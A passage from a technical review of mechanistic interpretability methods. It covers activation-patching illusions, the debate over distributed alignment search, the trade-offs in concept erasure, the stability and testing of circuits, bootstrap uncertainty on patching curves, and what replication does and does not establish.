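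A patched activation outside the natural region is harmless if it differs from natural activations only in directions that later layers ignore, but misleading if the unusual part causes the change in output.

### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda show how this can happen in an experiment that appears to work perfectly. The experiment is subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation vector that lies along a chosen direction. For a direction v of length 1, patching from h′ into h gives

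h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

Their toy network turns an input x into three activations, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. The signal passes through h₃. Activation h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Activation h₂ is strongly connected to the output but dormant, because it is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1, with activations (1, 0, 1), and we patch in the value from an input of 5, with activations (5, 0, 5), along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two activation vectors differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds 2 to h₁ and 2 to h₂. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. Patching h₃ would have given the same output.

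On a graph with h₁ on the horizontal axis and h₂ on the vertical, every natural activation lies on the horizontal axis. Natural activations therefore differ only in h₁, but the patch applies their difference diagonally, which moves the point to (3, 2). Setting h₂ to 2 changes the output, although no input to this network produces a nonzero h₂.

An intervention on a transformer's MLP activations can point to the wrong mechanism because many dimensions of the activation space have no effect on later computation. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 activations per token and then compresses them into the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no such effect.

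Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in sentences such as "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier work had traced how GPT-2 small completes such sentences and found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect. They searched for a direction that encodes which of the two names came first, both in the layer 8 MLP and in the residual stream just after it, and tested the two resulting directions on new names and sentence templates.

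The table shows the percentage of the logit gap between the two names that each patch removed. A patch that removes more than 100 per cent typically reverses the model's preference.

| What the patch replaces | Residual stream | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | 123.6% | −8% |
| The learned direction | 140.7% | 46.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 13.5% |

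In the residual stream, the three results were similar. No direction there is disconnected from everything, so the test removed the part that three attention heads important for the task cannot read. In the MLP, patching the learned direction removed almost half the gap, although patching the whole layer slightly widened it. Most of the learned direction's effect depended on the disconnected part. DAS found a direction with a stronger effect after the team replaced the MLP's weights with random ones.

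This may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that tracing had not identified. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated a standard fact edit with an intervention along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part, the intervention scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means that the model gives the new fact a probability of 1. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

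### Is it really an illusion?

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to calling these directions illusions. The group, which includes the inventors of DAS, points out that the test for illusions can also reject h₃, the one direction in the toy network that everyone accepts. Part of h₃ is disconnected too, because raising h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they remove that part and patch along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

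The objection depends on Wu and colleagues using the remainder at its actual length, 0.45. The original test first stretches the remainder to length 1, which gives the correct output of 5. A footnote in the reply says that stretching would make the result for h₃ worse, but it corrects the result. However, the misleading direction between h₁ and h₂ also gives 5 when its remainder is stretched. Without stretching it gives 2.6, which makes it look better than h₃. Neither version of the test singles out the misleading direction in the toy network, so Wu and colleagues are right that the test alone is not enough. The whole-layer patch and the random weights are stronger evidence against the MLP direction in GPT-2.

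Their second objection is that the effect was too weak to count as a discovery. Patching the MLP direction flipped only 4.2 per cent of the model's answers, compared with 74.8 per cent for the residual stream. They also show that the share of the logit gap a patch removes can mislead. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half the gap without visibly changing behaviour. But the typical gap in this task is much larger, at 3.5, which means odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Removing 46.7 per cent of it would cut the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a large change for one component even if the answer rarely flips.

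Their objection to a further experiment on facts is stronger. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained that way can easily overfit, so it is weak evidence about what DAS finds with a proper training set.

The two groups agree about what the patches do but disagree about how to describe it. One description is that the MLP plays no part in the task. The other is that the MLP contains two directions that both carry the order of the names but cancel each other out, and that patching one of them stops the cancellation. In the toy network the choice between descriptions is arbitrary, since rotating the axes makes the misleading direction look like the faithful one. Makelov and colleagues think the first description is more likely for GPT-2, because near-perfect cancellation should be rare. The result with random weights seems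 the stronger argument, because if the direction appears whatever the layer's weights are, finding it is not evidence about what the layer learned in training.

The practical advice to search the residual stream rather than an MLP is less controversial. The residual stream is safer because no signal at a given token position can bypass it. Both groups found a direction in the residual stream that flipped at least 70 per cent of answers.

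### How often does an intervention take the wrong route?

In an ordinary model, researchers have no ground truth for whether a patch worked for the right reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models. Each pathway consists of units that activate only when their input exceeds the highest value it reaches in normal runs on the test prompts, so the pathways do nothing in those runs. After a successful intervention, they switched the pathways off. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had worked through a planted pathway.

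Over about 1.4 million interventions, distance from the natural activations was useless as a warning sign of a misleading patch, although one would expect such a patch to land unusually far away. On prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", where the model has to choose between "he" and "she", distance to the nearest natural activation had an AUROC of 0.46 or less in every model. A score below 0.5 means the misleading successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did.

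Liu and Chen propose a test that forces neurons further downstream back into the range they occupy in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. The test identified misleading successes with an AUROC of 0.82 or more when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

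The most worrying result is that, when the planted pathways pushed neurons out of range in the pronoun task, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes relied mainly on those pathways. DAS uses gradient descent to find a direction that produces the required output, whether or not that direction uses the model's own route. The researchers deliberately made the pathways powerful, so the figure applies to cases where a shortcut exists and does not measure how often shortcuts exist.

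In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, no more than 0.8 per cent of successes depended on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, but it still found others that could switch the model between "is" and "are". About 30 per cent of those successes at the final token depended on out-of-range activity. The problem therefore seems rare in some models but not in all, and the low figures don't rule out pathways that keep every neuron within its usual range.

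### Removing one concept and damaging another

An intervention can also mislead when it uses the network's normal pathways, because it changes more than the researcher intended. Suppose half the requests in a dataset are harmful, and 90 per cent of the harmful ones mention a weapon, compared with 10 per cent of the harmless ones. To test whether the model refuses requests because they are harmful, a researcher erases harmfulness from the activations.

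Even if the researcher perfectly erases the information about harmfulness, a probe can still predict harmfulness with 90 per cent accuracy by detecting weapons. If the researcher keeps removing directions until no probe succeeds, they must also remove the information about weapons. A fall in refusals would then be ambiguous, because the model may have been reacting to weapons rather than to harmfulness. If the researcher stops earlier and refusals continue, some information about harmfulness may have survived.

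*How Reliable Are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2025) calls the two requirements completeness and selectivity, and reports a trade-off between them. A complete intervention entirely removes or replaces the target concept, and a selective one leaves other concepts unchanged. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different measure, which compares two probing tasks.) Incomplete erasure tends to make a concept look less important than it is, while unselective erasure tends to make it look more important.

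If weapons are equally common in harmful and harmless requests, for example because the dataset includes questions about museum swords, detecting weapons does not help a probe predict harm. But the model's own directions for weapons and harmfulness may still overlap. If their cosine similarity is 0.6, removing the harmfulness direction shortens the weapons signal to 80 per cent of its length, since √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8.

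Removing random directions, as in the amnesic probing study, is a weak control for damage to related concepts, because a random direction will rarely overlap much with them. A more direct check is to train new probes after the intervention, both for the target concept and for the concepts most likely to be damaged along with it.

### Backup pathways

The opposite error is to miss a component that matters. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. They were surprised to see this in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so makes backups useful.

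They also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the logit of the most likely next token, which can hide an effect even when no backup takes over. Suppose an attention layer raises the logit of "Paris" by 4, and a late MLP then lowers it by 2. If a researcher ablates the attention layer, the logit loses the 4, but the MLP also stops lowering it by 2, so it falls by only 2.

The researcher can separate the two effects by repeating the ablation with the later layers held at their original activations. The logit then falls by the full 4. Both numbers are correct, since the attention layer contributes 4 in a normal run and the model as a whole loses 2 without it. A researcher explaining how the model normally produces "Paris" would use the 4, while a developer predicting what will happen if the layer is removed would use the 2. Holding the later layers fixed creates a state that the network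 would not produce by itself, so this experiment carries the risks described above.

Backups can also lead researchers to overestimate a component's importance. In the task with Mary and John, some attention heads in GPT-2 copy the right name to the output, and others can act as their backups. If a researcher ablates the main heads first and then a backup, the second ablation may have a large effect even if the backup contributes little in a normal run.

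### The same patch with a different comparison or score

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Zhang and Nanda showing that patching results are sensitive to experimental design. Two of the main design choices are how to corrupt the input and how to score the output.

A researcher can corrupt the earlier sentence about Mary and John by swapping the names in the first clause, which changes their order but not who is involved. Adding random noise to the embeddings of the names disrupts both their order and their identities. A component that carries only the identities may therefore look important in the noise experiment and irrelevant in the swap experiment. Noise is also more likely to put the network in an unnatural state.

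The choice of score can matter just as much. Suppose a model gives "Mary", the right answer, a probability of 8 per cent, "John" 2 per cent and all other words 90 per cent. A patch then raises the logits of both names by 2.2, which lifts "Mary" to 40 per cent and "John" to 10 per cent. The patch has a large effect on the probability of the right answer but none on the logit gap between the names, because the component only made names in general more likely.

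Counting flipped answers is stricter still, and misses components that each contribute only part of the effect. When Wu and colleagues trained a DAS direction on each attention head in layer 8 separately, intervening on any single head did not flip the model's answers. Intervening on the layer's combined attention output flipped about 48 per cent of them. A researcher who tested only single heads would have concluded that attention in this layer was irrelevant.

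The size of the patch also matters. Liu and Chen cite work by Vaidyanathan and colleagues showing that patching estimates include interactions between components, which grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. If an output is a × b, changing a from 1 to 3 adds 2 when b is 1 and 6 when b is 3. Because the effect of a depends on b, patching a into a clean run can give a different result from patching it into a corrupted run.

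### Matching an algorithm to a random network

The interventions so far test one component or direction. Causal abstraction is more ambitious, and asks whether a network implements a whole algorithm. For the sentences about giving, the algorithm might first work out the order in which the names appear and then use that order to choose the answer. The test has three steps:

1. An alignment map re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates without losing any information, and the researcher assigns some of the coordinates to a variable in the algorithm, such as the order of the names.
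2. The researcher copies those coordinates from a run on one sentence into a run on another, converts the result back into activations and lets the network finish.
3. The researcher compares the network's answer with the answer the algorithm gives when the same variable takes its value from the first sentence.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of answers that match. DAS requires the map to be linear, essentially a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not.

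Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, any algorithm can be matched to any network that meets five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are, and no layer may lose information about the input. At every layer, each possible output must be obtainable from some activation. The layers must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and the network must solve the task.

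The proof works because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. No layer loses information, so the map has access to the entire input. After the swap in step 2, the coordinates can form a combination that never occurs in a normal run, and the map may convert it into any activation. The third assumption guarantees that some activation gives the answer the algorithm requires, so the map can be built to produce that activation. Without a swap, the coordinates have to convert back into the network's ordinary activations, so the network itself must already give the right answers.

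The theorem does not cover random networks, because they don't solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues tested them in experiments. With a flexible enough map, they reached 100 per cent accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. They could also match the algorithm to trained models too small to learn the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a model that had learned the task.

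In practice, though, the flexible maps had low accuracy when the training and test sentences had no names in common, apparently because they had memorised facts about particular names. In a separate experiment with a small network, accuracy for one of three proposed algorithms stayed at around 50 per cent whatever the map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that even their most flexible map was too small for that algorithm. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that a researcher could find it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

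Allowing only linear maps does not remove the problem entirely. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may supply part of the answer. The restriction is still reasonable if models represent the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do have such representations.

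Hewitt and Liang faced much the same difficulty with probes that could memorise anything, and similar controls apply here. A researcher can run the same search on a randomised network and score every map on names that were not used to fit it.

Even a map that passes these tests may not identify the mechanism. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under every corresponding intervention may not show where the network represents each variable. Locating the variables also requires each one to correspond to its own separate block of the network. An incompatible algorithm may also score just as high, so researchers should test the most plausible rivals with the same kind of map and look for interventions on which the algorithms' predictions differ.

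## How stable are measured causal effects and circuits?

A patch's effect can be measured exactly for one pair of inputs, but its average over all the requests a claim covers has to be estimated. That estimate needs a standard error and protection against selection bias, just as a probe's accuracy does.

Méloux and colleagues treat a component's effect as a random quantity because it depends on an input and a comparison input, both of which are sampled. They aim to estimate the average effect over all such pairs.

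### How much does an effect vary between inputs?

They measured this for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, which are the connections that carry one component's output to another. One task used the sentences about Mary and John. In the other, Greater-Than, the model must complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. In both tasks, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across inputs was often about half its mean.

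That much variation isn't a serious problem for a single edge, because with 100 independent inputs the standard error of the average would be 0.5/√100, or 5 per cent, of the mean.

Exact measurement is slow, so researchers usually approximate. Edge attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation before the patch. This assumes the rate stays constant. If the output is h² and a patch moves h from 1 to 3, the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8, but the gradient at h = 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4.

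With this approximation, the standard deviation across inputs often exceeded the mean. A researcher would need at least four times as many inputs for the same relative precision, and even unlimited inputs would not remove the error from assuming a linear effect. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) compared a similar approximation with exact patching on 1,000 autoencoder features. The correlation was 0.84 overall and above 0.95 among the top 5 per cent. The approximation therefore seems most reliable for the strongest effects, but weaker effects often determine which components a circuit includes.

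### How much do circuits overlap?

To find a circuit, a program typically averages each edge's score over the inputs and keeps the highest-scoring edges. An edge just above the cut-off in one sample may fall below it in the next. The Jaccard index measures how far two circuits agree:

J = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one

If two circuits of 10 edges each have 7 edges in common, they contain 13 distinct edges, so their Jaccard index is J = 7/13, or about 0.54. This is lower than the 70 per cent of each circuit's edges that also appear in the other.

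Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on 100 bootstrap samples of each dataset and compared the circuits in pairs. The mean index over eight combinations of model and task was 0.561, well below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as a minimum. For circuits of equal size, 0.561 means that each contains about 72 per cent of the other's edges. The index varied widely between combinations. The table gives the mean overlap, with the share of inputs on which the circuit's prediction differed from the full model's in brackets. In the agreement task, the model must choose the verb form that matches a singular or plural subject.

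| Model | Names | Greater-Than | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 (11%) | – | 1.00 (8%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 (66%) | 0.42 (21%) | 0.66 (80%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 (69%) | 0.33 (21%) | 0.69 (75%) |

The perfect score comes from a task where GPT-2's usual circuit was a single edge. Without that task, the average falls to 0.50. In four of the six Llama cases, the circuits disagree with the model on 66 to 80 per cent of inputs, so they hardly explain the model. Their instability is better evidence about the search method than about Llama. The GPT-2 result for names is more informative because those circuits mostly reproduce the model but still vary.

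Overlap was higher, at about 0.79 and 0.80, when the team generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. The team suggests that the general mechanism is more robust to such changes than individual edges are to resampling. But in Llama 3.2 1B, the error on the names task also fell from 66 per cent to about 15 per cent. Something besides the sampling probably changed, such as the size or make-up of the datasets, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

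Changing the method had a larger effect. In one example, two searches on the Greater-Than task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct combined scores across inputs differently and used different replacement activations. One circuit had 10 edges and the other had 28. They shared only three of the 35 distinct edges, an overlap of 0.086.

This score is low partly because the circuits differ in size. Even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one, the index could not have exceeded 10/28, or 0.36. In Llama 3.2 1B, two circuits for the names task have an index of only 0.016, although the larger one, with 448 edges, contains all seven edges of the smaller. Along with the Jaccard index, researchers should therefore report the circuits' sizes and how much of the smaller circuit the larger one contains.

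The searches do find some structure. Across 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, found with many different settings, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared, and the most common edge appeared in 92 per cent of circuits, a concentration that random selection would almost never produce.

A more worrying Llama result is that five of the Greater-Than circuits for the Instruct model, with between 10 and 23 edges, all disagree with the model on 20 per cent of inputs and get the same score on a finer measure of error. They may all capture the same computation, or their edges may make almost no difference, in which case a circuit with no edges would do just as well. The paper does not report an empty or random circuit for comparison.

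### Testing a circuit against a null hypothesis

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) designed tests that make comparisons of this kind. They applied the tests to four published circuits, two of which were the names and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small. The other two, from toy transformers, were an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, and a docstring circuit, which fills in variable names in Python documentation. They also tested two artificial networks whose correct circuits they knew in advance.

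| Test | Null hypothesis | To pass, the data must |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40 to 60 per cent of inputs | not reject it |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the remaining network's scores are unrelated to the full model's | not reject it |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing a needless edge does, over 90 per cent of the time | not reject it for any edge |
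| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90 per cent of the time | reject it |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more harm than removing a random circuit at most 90 per cent of the time | reject it |

The minimality test required examples of unnecessary edges, which were created by adding a random path to the circuit and removing one of the edges that path introduced.

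Both artificial circuits passed the three stricter tests (the first three in the table). The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, while the circuits for names and Greater-Than failed all three. The paper gives conflicting minimality results for the docstring circuit. The main results list a pass, but an appendix reports a failure and finds that fewer than half of the circuit's edges can be distinguished from unnecessary ones.

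The equivalence test is harsh in one respect, because it counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scored 3.49 wherever the model scored 3.50 would fail. The names circuit outscored GPT-2 on 24 per cent of inputs, and the Greater-Than circuit did so on 7 per cent, but these percentages don't measure how close the scores were.

The independence test can be too lenient because, with a small sample, it may fail to reject the null hypothesis for a bad circuit. The induction dataset had only 40 sequences, so the induction circuit's passing result is weaker evidence than it looks. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a faulty circuit.

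In the sufficiency test, a circuit has to beat at least 96 of 100 random circuits. The names and Greater-Than circuits passed even when the random circuits had 90 per cent of the model's edges. The other two passed against random circuits with 30 per cent of the edges. A large random circuit can fail because it lacks one essential edge, so beating it is less impressive than it sounds. If ten edges are essential and each has a 90 per cent chance of being included, all ten will be present only 35 per cent of the time. Still, the result shows that the published circuits are not arbitrary collections of edges.

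All four circuits passed the partial necessity test when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model.

About half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit, and a fifth of those in the names circuit, could also be removed without making either much less faithful. If a circuit has that many dispensable edges, another search could easily return different ones in their place, and the circuit would be just as faithful.

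### Do different edges mean a different mechanism?

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", and must predict "D". They varied how common the words were while keeping the task the same, and drew three separate datasets for each of five conditions. With five Pythia models, this gave 75 circuits. Their search method removes edges one by one and measures the effect of each removal with a real patch, which avoids the errors of gradient approximation.

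The circuits still varied, even between datasets with equally common words. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits found from such datasets had an average Jaccard index of only 0.385, compared with 0.366 for words from different frequency bands. Yet a circuit tested on another dataset from the same band kept, on average, between 99 and 102 per cent of its accuracy in each of the five models. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to match the full circuits almost exactly in every model except the smallest.

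A control experiment tested whether the procedure could detect two mechanisms where two existed. It used small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on the first token: copy a word from the prompt, or give an answer memorised in training. In six of these networks, separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule, which were interchangeable, and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Applying a circuit to the other rule gave 58 per cent accuracy on a choice between two answers.

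The evidence that all frequency bands share one mechanism is weaker than Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest. They report that edges specific to one band help the other bands almost as much. In Pythia-1.4b, adding these edges to those shared by all conditions raised accuracy by 0.76 on their own band and 0.73 on the others. But 0.76 is also the entire accuracy gap between the shared edges and the full circuit, and the own-band gain equals this gap in all five models. They also report that edges found in only one band contribute almost nothing. The experiment therefore seems to have added all of the circuit's remaining edges, including many that most bands have in common, which we would expect to help every band.

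Another test swapped activations at the final token between prompts from different bands. In the three smallest models, the swap took place at the last layer, where that activation alone determines the output, so the swap would have succeeded whatever mechanism had produced the activation.

Circuits also did slightly better on their own band, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. The team attributes this advantage to the type of ablation because the advantage was not significant with two other types. With one of those, however, the estimated advantage in the three largest models was larger, at 5 to 7 points, but too uncertain to reach significance. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with common words scored only 72 per cent on rarer words, while circuits found with rarer words scored 92 per cent on common words.

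The results from repeated datasets within one band avoid most of these problems and answer part of the instability finding, since they show that a low Jaccard index is not good evidence that two circuits compute different things. However, this applies only to circuits that work. The team also tried a gradient method like the one Méloux and colleagues used. In the four larger models, its circuits reached at most 15 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 to 96 per cent for the team's own circuits of the same size. The unstable Llama circuits that rarely match the model's predictions may be wrong.

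Equal accuracy between circuits also doesn't support claims about particular edges. The claim that GPT-2 sends the name through a certain connection depends on that connection being right, and the next circuit found may not include it.

### Separating noise from interchangeable routes

Suppose two searches return circuits A and B, which have different edges but are equally accurate. The extra edges may be surplus ones that each search picked up by chance. Or the model may have several routes that can each do the job, in which case the search has to choose between them. A further possibility is that the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts and the two samples contained different mixtures. These explanations predict different results:

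| Experiment | Surplus edges | Interchangeable routes | Different mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A on B's prompts | Works | Works | Fails |
| Remove from the model the edges found only in A | No change | No change | A's prompts fail |
| Also remove those found only in B | No change | Behaviour fails | Both sets of prompts fail |

Bayat Makou and colleagues' best evidence comes from running one circuit on the other's prompts, which cannot distinguish surplus edges from interchangeable routes. Removing both sets of edges would separate the two cases, unless the model has another route. They acknowledge that only targeted ablation of multiple circuits would show that the model itself has redundant routes.

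Collecting more prompts also helps, because surplus edges should gradually disappear. But the circuit may not be unique even if large samples agree on it. In the earlier example with three circuits that fit equally well, units A and B each copy the input, so a program that always tests A first will always return the same circuit. Researchers should therefore vary the order in which the program removes edges while keeping the data fixed.

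Varying the cut-off is also useful, but it tests how much a circuit depends on the pruning rather than on the sample. *CIRCUS* (2026) prunes one graph of edge scores in many ways and records how often each edge survives. All the pruned versions use the same scores, so an edge can survive every time and still be a product of the sample.

Some variation between circuits reflects differences in how a model handles different prompts, rather than noise or redundancy. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the names task and found that the circuits grouped by prompt format. The order of the two people's roles mattered most in GPT-2, and the wording mattered most in Pythia. Averaging over all the prompts may therefore produce a circuit that the model doesn't use for any of them.

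### Putting uncertainty on a layer-wise patching curve

The same grouping affects plots of patching effect by layer. Suppose a researcher patches every layer on 500 prompts, 50 from each of ten sentence templates. At layer 14, the average effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the effect varies between prompts from one template with a standard deviation of 0.5. Treating the prompts as independent gives a standard error of

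√((0.4² + 0.5²) / 500) ≈ 0.03

The correct figure for a claim about new templates is

√(0.4²/10 + 0.5²/500) ≈ 0.13

Adding thousands of prompts from the same ten templates would barely reduce it. Patching more tokens in each prompt would help even less.

A bootstrap should therefore draw whole prompt families, such as templates, with replacement, then draw prompts within each. It should keep the results for all layers of a prompt together, so that errors they share can cancel when the researcher compares layers. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) resamples in this order but has only three templates in some settings. Three templates allow ten combinations, and on average one resample in nine consists of the same template drawn three times. The paper sensibly warns about the small number and also reports intervals that resample only the items. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026)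 resamples models first, then datasets, then pairs of inputs, so that its intervals also account for variation between models.

Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, put 95 per cent bands on patching curves for two models that read bar charts. They used 100 questions to choose a layer for a later experiment, then tested that layer on 400 questions about different charts. But they computed the bands by resampling individual questions, so the bands may be too narrow if several questions concern the same chart.

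Each band also covers only its own layer. If the errors at 28 layers were independent, at least one 95 per cent band would miss the true value 76 per cent of the time. Neighbouring layers share much of their error, so the actual probability is lower, but claims about the shape of the curve still need wider bands. To set their width, the researcher can record the largest deviation at any layer in each resample, measured in standard errors, and use the 95th percentile of those deviations at every layer. If the same data were used to choose which heads or layers to patch, the bootstrap has to repeat that choice in each resample. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps its selected heads fixed and states that its intervals depend on them.

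#### Random directions of equal size

For a patching curve, a random control vector should have the same length as the change the patch makes. The researcher adds it at the same layer and token, on the same prompts, and plots the difference between the patch's effect and the control's. Each layer needs its own comparison because sensitivity can change greatly with depth. Sarkar and Deka found that in Gemma 2 2B, the gradient score a feature needed to rank in the top 2 per cent fell twentyfold between layers 1 and 23.

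Random vectors sometimes have a noticeable effect. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that they made some Qwen models drift towards English. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), steering raised a model's average rating from 3.48 to 3.82, while ten sets of random vectors of the same length lowered it to between 1.90 and 2.80. Because the random vectors had a larger effect in the opposite direction, a plot of absolute changes would have made the real vectors look weaker than the random ones.

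The number of random directions also limits how small a p-value can be. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports an average steering gain of 0.124, with controls near zero. It used only 20 control directions of each kind per comparison, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper rightly treats those individual comparisons as descriptive.

Beating random directions is also a fairly weak test, because most directions in a large space have little to do with anything the network computes. *SteerCheck* (2026) adds control directions drawn from the eight along which activations vary most, and others built from the original pairs of examples with their signs randomly flipped. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows why such controls are needed. In Qwen, the steering vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.544, compared with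 0.175 for a random direction. But a vector for a different task, scaled to the same length, had an effect of 0.665, so the intended vector's advantage over a random direction was not specific to its task. In Llama, the other task's vector had almost no effect.

#### More than one comparison input

A patching curve also depends on the comparison input. The researcher should pair each prompt with several comparison inputs of the same kind, such as different replacement names, and average the results for each prompt before resampling. Otherwise, the curve may reflect a few unusual names.

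Different kinds of comparison, such as swapped names and random noise, need separate curves because they test for different information. If a peak appears at layer 14 with swapped names but at layer 9 with noise, averaging the curves would hide the difference, so researchers should report each peak with the comparison that produced it. Circuits can also change with the strength of the noise, as they did when Méloux and colleagues added noise to GPT-2's embeddings at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between the circuits varied most at around 0.2.

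## What should be replicated and reported before a mechanism is claimed?

A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary if the same team drew a new set of prompts of the same kind and analysed them in the same way. It cannot predict what would happen with another model, method or team. Testing that requires a replication, but researchers use the word "replication" for several different experiments.

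| What changes | What agreement supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same code, same data) | The code produces the published numbers | Whether the code is right |
| The prompts | The result holds for prompts of that kind | Whether it holds for other kinds |
| The probe's random seed | The result does not depend on how the probe's training started | Errors from the sample of prompts |
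| The model's training run | Training this design on this data tends to produce the result | Whether other designs would |
| The model | The result extends to the models tested | Whether it extends to the rest |
| The method | The result is not an artefact of one tool | Errors that both methods share |
| The team | The result does not depend on choices the original team left out of its paper | Confounds in materials that both teams use |

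Retraining a probe takes seconds, but retraining a large language model can cost millions, and few developers release several versions of a model trained from different random starts. Researchers can therefore rarely test whether a finding would hold in a new training run. The Pythia family is an exception, and Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used nine of its training runs at each of four sizes to follow attention heads that attend to the previous token. In all four sizes, these heads typically appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. The layer where they formed was less consistent. In the smallest model, it tended to be layer 3 or 4, depending on the run.

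The growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. This agreement over timing is a little less striking than it looks, because any two curves that start near zero and rise once will correlate strongly. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models rely on them. Still, the contrast between timing and position is a useful warning that when a model is retrained, a function found in layer 18 is more likely to recur than its exact position.

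Trott proposes that researchers specify in what respect two models share a mechanism. Components might perform the same function, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to similar components or occupy a similar region of weight space. A finding can generalize to another model in one of these respects but not in the others.

### The same curve without the same mechanism

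In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku selects a rhyme before it writes the line. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model ended the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break.

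Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the same kind of intervention on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using features from cross-layer transcoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders. All seven tested combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme gave a curve like Anthropic's, flat at every position but one. However, the effective position was the last token of the prompt, just before the rhyme word, or in one case the token before that. Intervening at the line break had no effect on the rhyme.

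A control with randomly chosen features accounts for much of the resemblance. In 25 of 30 draws, the random feature also had its largest effect on the word it promotes most at the last token. The spike's location therefore mostly reflects where any added vector has the most influence on the next word. The spike's size was more informative, but only two of the seven combinations made the new word likely enough to change the text (probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85). In another, the probability rose 33,860-fold but reached only 0.009.

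Jacopin then let the models write the whole line after an intervention at the line break. With one set of Gemma features, the injected word "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines, while the rhyme at the end changed little. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out."

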